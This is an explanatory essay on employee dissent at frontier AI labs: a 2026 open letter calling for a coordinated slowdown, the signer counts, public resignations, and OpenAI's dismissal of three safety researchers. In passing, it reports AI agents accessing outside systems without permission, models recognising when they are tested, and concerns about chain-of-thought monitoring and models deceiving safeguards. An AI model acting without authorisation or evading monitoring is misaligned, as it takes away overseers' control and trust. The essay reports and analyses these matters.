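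Comments collected by thezvi show that people who signed the same one-sentence statement disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, described a "deadly race" and said that surviving it required a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want such a slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, was against stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan.

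*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, lists 1,134 signers. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Seventy signers left a public comment. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher whom the company later dismissed, put it at 1,386 in a post that thezvi quotes.

About 82% of the eventual signers were on the list by the end of the first day. Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating before it was published, and the organisers had evidently gathered many names in private, so the first signers did not have to stand alone in public. Publishing the count did not lead to another rush of signatures as large as the first, perhaps because the organisers had already reached most of the likely signers.

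### How large a share signed?

Wang guessed that the 1,386 signers were about 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. If so, the labs employed about 13,900 to 17,300 people in total.

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, calculated a lower share on the evening of the launch, and thezvi reproduces his figures. Trask counted signers by searching the letter's website for each company's name and took employee counts from LinkedIn.

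| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Dividing Wang's later total of 1,386 by Trask's count of 26,259 employees gives 5.3%. Even that is a little too high, because some of the 1,386 worked at Meta and other companies that Trask left out.

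LinkedIn counts of employees may be too high, since anyone can claim to work at a company. Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach about 8,000. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a guide to the company's leadership last updated in May, put Anthropic's staff at around 3,000, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimated 4,747 in June. Anthropic's 546 signers were between 10% and 18% of its staff, depending on which figure is right.

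By the lowest of these figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had 7,500 employees between them. If Wang's guess is right, all the other labs together had about 6,400 to 9,800. That is possible if LinkedIn also greatly overstates Google's AI staff, but the low figures for OpenAI and Anthropic were several months old, and both companies were hiring quickly. Her guess could be about right for researchers alone, but it is probably too high for all employees, for whom a share of around 5% is easier to defend.

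The three researchers OpenAI dismissed, including Wang, also said that nearly 400 of its employees had signed, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. This fits Trask's count of 350 on the first evening, since the number of signers kept growing. On these headcounts, 400 people could be 4% to 9% of the company.

These percentages don't measure how many employees agreed with the letter. Some who didn't sign may have opposed it, while others may never have seen it or dislike signing things. thezvi also thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. If so, top researchers signed at a higher rate than staff overall partly because someone had asked them to.

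### When management agrees

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's co-founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies then endorsed the letter. Gold reported that OpenAI told CNN it hoped to contribute to work on the subject led by the US government. Altman said in a podcast that day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

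This made signing much safer. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive and with a position her company had already taken. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also had the highest share of signers in Trask's figures. Its leaders' support may have encouraged people to sign, but the company also attracts employees who worry about AI risk, and the percentages don't show how much each factor mattered.

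A signature is weaker evidence of dissent when signing is safe. An OpenAI employee who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 was challenging how the company treated its critics, but two years later the company could thank the same employee for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of its OpenAI and Anthropic signatories may have been deeply unhappy with their companies, while others were supporting company policy.

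A Meta employee's signature may be more informative. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta declined to comment on the letter. A junior employee who signed could not assume that Zuckerberg approved, though she could at least point to Zhao's signature.

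Management's agreement makes the letter stronger evidence of concern among the people with the best view of the technology. Some of those who said publicly that it might get out of control also profit from it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Before the letter, a researcher at OpenAI might have suspected that people at Google shared her worry. Afterwards they could look up each other's names. Even if nothing else came of the letter, this could make the next one easier to organise.

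Critics doubted the executives' motives. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. Others suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The signers answered that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. In effect, the companies have thresholds too. Each might slow down if enough others did, but none wants to go first. This explains why the signers turned to a government, but it also means an executive can sign the letter without delaying a launch.

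The government did not respond as the signers had hoped. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The signers had not asked for a pause, but his remark gave them little reason to expect help with the tools they did want. A few days earlier, state lawmakers had asked the labs to agree on a common pace among themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Schulman had already suggested that the labs begin without waiting for the federal government.

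A commenter on thezvi's post thought employees' letters work when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, as in November 2023, and doubted that this letter would change US policy. Another, who said he sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are useful because officials can point to them to justify acting. The first commenter's view fits these three cases fairly well. OpenAI's board could not run the company without its staff, but the US government doesn't depend on AI researchers in the same way.

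Employees could use the same pressure against a release, but a letter opposing one would be harder to organise. *Pacing the Frontier* needed no secret information, so its organisers could approach people at several companies. To persuade colleagues that a particular model was unsafe, an employee would probably have to show them confidential test results, and she might have only a few weeks before the launch. Too few people might be allowed to see those results to reach anyone's threshold for joining. Bard was an exception, because Google's employees could see its mistakes for themselves.

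## Why do some employees leave, and what does leaving change?

An employee can resign without waiting for colleagues, so leaving is easier to organise than a joint letter, though she often gives up more by doing it. Some employees leave quietly, some resign with a public warning, and some leave to found or join a competitor.

Some employees who leave also issue a warning, join a competitor, or do both. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in late 2024 and warned publicly in January 2025 that the race to build AGI was a risky gamble, according to Fortune (2025). Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI with a warning in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month.

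Most of the best-known employees who left objected to their company's priorities or to the pace of the whole field. None is reported to have resigned over a single model. David Robinson's complaint comes closest to a dispute about a release, because he objected to how OpenAI handles all its launches.

### Leaving to start a competitor

A group of researchers left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic. They criticised OpenAI's lack of focus on safety and wanted to develop AI in a more controlled way, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. OpenAI announced the departure of their leader, Dario Amodei, in friendly terms and wished the new project well. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei later told Fortune, in Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Anthropic was worth $183 billion by then, but in 2021 few people would have seen leaving OpenAI to start it as a safe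 way to get rich.

Employees who leave to start a competitor can run it the way they wanted their old employer to operate. In September 2023, Anthropic published a promise to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. By May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own safety frameworks. Anthropic may have set an example for them, but governments were also asking for such rules at the time.

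The founders left OpenAI to be more careful, but they also added another strong company to the race. Five years later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its strictest commitment, a promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, a founder and its chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense for one company to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary that quotes him, accepts his reasoning and finds it all the more worrying.

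Anthropic's supporters can answer that the race would have happened anyway and it is better to have a cautious company near the front. Their argument depends on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

### Jan Leike, May 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both left in the week that OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Leike then wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*). He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders for a long time.

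Leike described years of disagreement about priorities, so his resignation was probably not just a protest against the rushed tests of GPT-4o, despite the timing. Fortune later reported that OpenAI had never given his team the promised 20% of the company's computing power. In reply to Leike's posts, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

Leike called leaving "one of the hardest things I have ever done" because he thought the work was urgent, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*. A safety researcher who resigns may have to give up the research as well as the salary. Leike could continue his research at Anthropic, so he had less to give up because its founders had left OpenAI before him.

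### February 2026

Two resignations in one week of February 2026 were widely reported together, though the two people had little in common. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on 9 February and planned to study poetry. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to NE Herald's *'World in peril’*. He had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted.

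Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, gave a much more specific reason for leaving. She resigned in a New York Times article over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT, a product decision unrelated to dangerous capabilities. She wrote that users had trusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor", and she feared that advertising revenue would push OpenAI to exploit it. Tech Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would label advertisements and would not let them influence ChatGPT's answers, but that Hitzig doubted those promises would last.

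### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pre-training. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, partly because of its reputation for safety. He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. More than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next morning, according to Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

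Coxon fears a model that can design a better version of itself, because each version could design a better one and the process might soon become too fast for people to supervise. Models are already getting harder to check because they often recognise when someone is testing them. A careful company would slow down, but he thinks a company in a race can't. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (2026).

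Coxon criticised his two employers for different reasons. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. This applies a version of the "someone else will release it anyway" argument to a whole company. Coxon called it a hubristic gamble that should not start in a private company's chat messages.

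Coxon's warning is narrower than its most famous line, that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He told CNN that current models pose no extinction risk because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

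Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that before resigning, Coxon took his concerns to his bosses and thought about moving to a safety job at Anthropic. He decided against the move because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". At first he meant only to leave, but he later concluded that resigning in public might do some good.

#### What he gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) reported that its more than 2,500 employees expected an enormous windfall. Anthropic's *Announcements* dates the start of its roadshow, the presentations to investors before the sale, to 10 November, about when Coxon's first shares would have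 vested if he had stayed.

Nobody has published the value of his shares. As an illustration, if Anthropic had granted him $4 million worth, vesting evenly over four years with the first part due after six months, he would have received $500,000 by waiting two more months. He also gave up the chance to earn the other $3.5 million, but that would have taken another three and a half years of work at Anthropic, so $500,000 is the better measure of what it cost him to leave in September instead of November.

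He still owns shares in OpenAI, which is a possible motive for damaging Anthropic, but he was at least as harsh about OpenAI.

#### How Anthropic and its staff responded

Anthropic did not immediately comment. A few days later it defended its safeguards and asked for regulation that would allow the pace of new releases to be verifiably controlled, according to M24Digital's *Anthropic respondió a las alarmas de Jacob Coxon* (2026). Later that month Amodei proposed slowing frontier development. Coxon's posts may have influenced the timing, but in June, before he resigned, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause.

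Coxon and Anthropic agreed that competition was dangerous and that AI companies needed external limits. They disagreed about how to act responsibly until those limits exist. Anthropic thought it should keep building, because a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. Coxon thought this reasoning keeps the race going, and he did not want to take part.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it act as people intend). Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

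Hubinger endorsed a little less than Coxon claimed. "Within the next decade" runs to 2036, while "by the end of the decade" probably means 2030. A chance of a little over 10% also means Hubinger considers survival much more likely than extinction.

#### His testimony

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin, who wanted to pass a package of AI bills. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he said. One proposal was a "kill switch" to shut down AI systems that get out of control. Coxon thought this might help in the short term but said "some kind of slowdown" was necessary, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

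His claim about control was too broad, since companies get their models to do what users want most of the time. Marks said more accurately that researchers can make good behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it. The lack of a guarantee matters more as models become more powerful.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also testified. So did Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send people after Menin's office warned that it could compel them to appear.

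### David Robinson, October 2026

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He had left by early October 2026, when The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson objected to iterative deployment. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, in a passage that The Indian Express quotes. He traced the practice to a culture that starts with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He thought it was becoming too dangerous to strengthen safeguards only after something had gone wrong, because the models' abilities were growing faster than researchers' understanding of how to align them.

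He pointed to recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without permission and safeguards failed to stop them. He wrote that a company where such incidents are possible is "no place to grow artificial minds", because those minds might outsmart people and not do what people want.

#### Nuclear power and aviation

Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow safety methods from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers build in enough separate protections that no single fault or mistake causes a disaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued that AI labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor", even though an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than any single meltdown.

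Redundancy can make a system much safer. Suppose a dangerous system has three safeguards and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. But if one hidden cause disables all three once in 1,000 times, a disaster is about 1,000 times more likely. A model that can deceive one safeguard may be able to deceive the others, so an AI company needs safeguards that work in different ways, and adding more of the same kind may achieve little.

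Supporters of iterative deployment could use the same comparison in their favor. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly through trial and error, as investigators studied fatal accidents and engineers changed their designs. Robinson's argument is strongest where AI differs from aviation, since the world survives a plane crash but might not be able to correct a permanent loss of control over AI.

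Engineers also understand a reactor much better than anyone understands a large AI model. Robinson accepts this in his second proposal. According to Mint, he wrote that before companies build significantly more capable systems, they need "new science" to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. So he was asking for a limit on development as well as more careful releases. A company could adopt aviation's checklists next month, but nobody knows how long the new science would take.

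#### Why he didn't stay

Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in how OpenAI thinks, but found this next to impossible because the company moved so fast, Tom's Hardware reported. He did not blame a threat of punishment. At a company that "sprints from one launch to the next", as he put it, the people who could change the process are always busy getting the next model out.

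OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

Both sides have some evidence. OpenAI acted preventively when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. But it paused training after its agents had already reached outside systems without permission, which is the pattern Robinson described. The outside evaluators could help settle the question if OpenAI lets them check whether its safeguards can fail together.

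### Does a costly exit make a warning more believable?

Cynics say that AI researchers develop moral objections only once they are rich, and there is some evidence for this. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably received their shares first.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Coxon is an imperfect counterexample to the cynics' view, because after about three years at OpenAI he could perhaps afford to lose his Anthropic shares. Hubinger and Marks's support for Coxon is harder for cynics to explain, because they still worked at Anthropic and could lose by it.

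Wealthy employees who resign may be sincere, even if their money influences when they speak out. Someone with savings can afford to resign over a doubt, while a colleague with a mortgage may share that doubt but have to stay. Senior employees are also more likely to own vested shares, and reporters are more likely to notice when they leave.

When an employee gives up a fortune to leave, outsiders have good reason to think she means what she says. Her sacrifice doesn't prove that her warning is right, because people have given up a great deal for beliefs that turned out to be false.

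An example with invented numbers shows the limit. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain warning is correct. If it is correct, 60% of researchers would come to believe it, and if it is wrong, 30% would believe it anyway. The outsider then learns, beyond any doubt, that one randomly chosen researcher sincerely believes it. The chance that the warning is correct rises to

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24) = 33%.

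If an outsider is already certain that a departing employee sincerely believes her warning, learning that she gave up ten times as much to leave would not make the outsider more confident that the warning is correct. A real leaver's belief is even weaker evidence than the same belief in an employee chosen at random. Among thousands of employees at frontier labs, at least one would probably believe the warning strongly enough to resign whether or not it was correct.

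An outsider has to look at an employee's reasons for leaving to learn more. Coxon's prediction that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 is hard to test, because "could" allows almost any outcome. Robinson's claim that OpenAI has too little redundancy is easier to examine, at least for someone with access to the company.

Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. So Coxon was not alone in taking the possibility seriously, but the survey is only limited evidence of the risk, because the researchers were also giving opinions about something that has never happened.

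### The people who stay

Leaving changes the group that makes the next decision. Suppose 8 of the 20 people on a safety team (40%) doubt a release. Five of them resign, and the company replaces them with people who have no doubts. Now 3 of the 20 (15%) are doubters. Nobody has changed their mind and the model is no safer, but a manager who asks for opinions will hear much less disagreement.

The result depends on who replaces them. If the company hires nobody, 3 of the remaining 15 people have doubts, or 20%. If it replaces everyone who left and 40% of the new people have doubts, as in the original team, the share is 25%. Both shares are below the original 40% because everyone who left had doubts.

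These percentages may understate the loss, because the first people to resign are often the ones most willing to argue. If the first of the six hypothetical doubters resigns, the other five stay silent, because each was waiting for someone else to speak.

Replacements also need time to learn what their predecessors knew. Someone who has overseen 12 safety reports knows which problems recur and which promises the company made last time. A replacement may be just as worried about the model but not know where to look for problems.

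OpenAI has lost many experienced employees. Fortune (2024) named eight who followed Leike and Sutskever out of the company, including the co-founder John Schulman. By October 2026, OpenAI had also lost its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, according to Mint. Outsiders can't tell how these departures changed the share of doubters, because they don't know what the replacements think, and some of the people who left may have gone for better pay or more interesting work.

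A company can try to hire people who would put safety above money. In August, Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate wrote on an anonymous workplace site that he had admitted he "would not be happy". The question may put off a few people who mainly want the money, but others can guess the answer the interviewer wants.

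A public resignation removes one doubter, as a quiet departure does, but it can also encourage the people who stay and may make it less risky for them to speak up. Coxon, who resigned publicly, asked other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. Hubinger and Marks published their views in answer to him, so a nervous colleague could see that two respected people at Anthropic had spoken and still worked there.

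The effect of leaving also depends on the employee's job. Coxon trained models, so Anthropic lost someone who was helping to make them more capable. Leike and Robinson worked on safety. Losing a safety researcher does more damage to a company's caution than losing a pre-training researcher who is equally hard to replace, but losing the pre-training researcher does more to slow the company down. One departure probably has little effect on the pace of a company with thousands of staff.

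### What leavers gain

A former employee can criticise the company without asking a manager's permission or worrying about her next review, though her confidentiality agreement still binds her. Coxon acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets, according to Gizmodo, which was amazed by the reaction to what it considered old news. AI executives had been talking about extinction for years, but it was new for someone to give up a job and shares over it.

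The attention gave Coxon access to lawmakers. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already been calling for regulation, agreed with his concerns and said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon also testified to council members in New York, giving them an account of the industry that no company had approved. The hearing is evidence that employees who leave can reach lawmakers, but the council was still considering the bills when he testified, so it is not yet clear whether they can change the law.

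Resignations can attract less attention as they become more common. Robinson opened his essay by admitting that announcing his departure from OpenAI had become "something of a cliché" and that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". People who leave later may need to reveal new facts to attract the same interest, but those are the facts their confidentiality agreements are most likely to cover.

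Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. An OpenAI employee who asks for a new model's test results may see a problem while there is still time to fix it, but a former employee has to wait for the system card like everyone else. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 about six weeks after Robinson's essay appeared. He could comment freely on the model, but he no longer had any part in deciding what its safety report would contain.

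## How do companies treat employees who dissent?

Coxon and Robinson chose when to leave and what to say about it. Other critics keep their jobs, and some are dismissed. When a company dismisses a critic, outsiders suspect retaliation, which means dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing someone for raising a concern. Retaliation is hard to establish because the critic may also have broken a rule, and the company usually holds most of the evidence about which of the two led to the dismissal.

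### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. The dispute began with a news story about a model, but it is about how the researchers handled information, not whether OpenAI should release a model.

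All three worked on safety. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, which Wang co-authored, on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the notes it writes while working through a problem. Researchers read these notes to find out why a model did something. By 2026 some AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. The three argued inside OpenAI that such models would be harder to understand and control.

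Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. According to the letter the three later wrote, she coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* adopted.

#### The leak inquiry

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak. The fullest account of the investigation is a later Wall Street Journal report, which appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

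According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research. Greenblatt denies it and told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters.

Balesni and Korbak had both been in touch with Greenblatt for work. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that companies avoid the less readable designs, and by August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak dealt with Greenblatt because METR had hired him to help interpret the records of the break-in. They communicated through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

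In September, OpenAI's security team called several employees to meetings and asked three of them, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The team saw that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, the company dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building, according to his post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

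#### The reasons they say OpenAI gave

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He told the Journal that the company had objected to his using "unsanctioned channels" with a third party. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

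Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Both men say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

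Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked for it to be removed nearly a year earlier, but it wasn't. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and she says she reported this at once and shared nothing. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it isn't clear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

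#### The letter and the reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of the article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as writing that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time".

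They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as thezvi quotes them.

OpenAI responded in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company said its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. It agreed that the whole industry needed to keep models monitorable and said it was finalising contracts with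 outside assessors. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a "pattern of misconduct".

#### What is agreed, disputed and unpublished

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after a leak inquiry, that the inquiry covered their use of Signal, and that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. Both also say they support the letter's recommendations. They dispute whether any confidential information left the company improperly, whether the researchers' contacts with outsiders followed the rules, and why OpenAI dismissed them.

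OpenAI has not published the policies it says the three broke or its evidence, and it has not explained the wider breach of trust it alleges. The three say they never received a written explanation either. In its statement, the company does not accuse them of being the source of The Information's article.

OpenAI may have found a serious breach, punished critics on a pretext, or run a poor investigation. On the day of the letter, Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. Later that month, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

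OpenAI had a real news story to investigate, so it probably did not start the inquiry just to get rid of three critics, though it could still have used the inquiry that way later. It would help most to know how the company treated everyone else it questioned. Retaliation would look much more likely if other employees had messaged outsiders in the same way, criticised nothing and kept their jobs.

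#### What happened next

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted it to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November.

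The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Neither employee is reported to have been punished, but if the Times report is right, nobody acted on their warning.

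None of the three researchers is reported to have sued. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its control of its agents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on employment law. It alleges that the break-in resulted from a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

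OpenAI's 16 November agreements with outside assessors made some of the rules for staff clearer. OpenAI approves in advance which employees can speak freely to assessors from Apollo Research, NPR reported. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee it hasn't approved can't raise a serious doubt with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. In October, Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors "what's really going on".

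### Four earlier disputes

In four earlier cases, the employees' complaints and the companies' responses varied widely. Only Shane Jones and Ryan Beiermeister objected to the release of a product.

| Employee and company | What they said | To whom | Company's position | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | An image generator was unsafe and Microsoft should withdraw it | Managers, then the public, lawmakers, a regulator and the board | It welcomed his testing and had proper channels for concerns | Those channels had not fixed the problem |
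| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | The company's security was too weak | Colleagues, leaders and board members | He had leaked information, and his security concerns were not the reason | The document was harmless and such sharing was normal |
| Benjamin De Kraker, xAI, 2025 | The coming Grok 3 ranked below some competitors at coding | The public, on X | By his account, the post revealed confidential information | It was an opinion about a model already known to exist |
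| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | A planned "adult mode" could harm users | Colleagues | She had discriminated against a male colleague, and her concerns were not the reason | The accusation was false |

#### Shane Jones

Jones was a software engineering manager at Microsoft who, in his own time, tested its image generator, Copilot Designer, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In December 2023 he reported to Microsoft that he could get the tool to produce harmful images. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, and he then published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw DALL-E 3. He says Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete the letter, which he did.

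In March 2024, CNBC reported that Jones had written to the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer regulator, and to Microsoft's board. He wrote that Copilot Designer could produce violent and sexualised pictures even from innocent requests, and that Microsoft should withdraw it until it had better safeguards. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies and appreciated his work. Within days it blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, but kept the product available.

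Jones still worked at Microsoft when he went public. He had asked the company to withdraw a product and gone to a regulator when it didn't, which tests a company's tolerance more than a general warning about AI does. Microsoft didn't fire him, but the demand that he delete his letter, if he described it accurately, could still have discouraged his colleagues from speaking up.

#### Leopold Aschenbrenner

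Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that the company was not protecting its secrets well enough from foreign spies. After a security incident he shared it with board members, and he says he received a formal warning for doing so. He had also refused to sign the November 2023 letter calling for Altman's return. thezvi summarises this account in *OpenAI #8* and stresses that it is only Aschenbrenner's side.

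OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work, including his description of its security.

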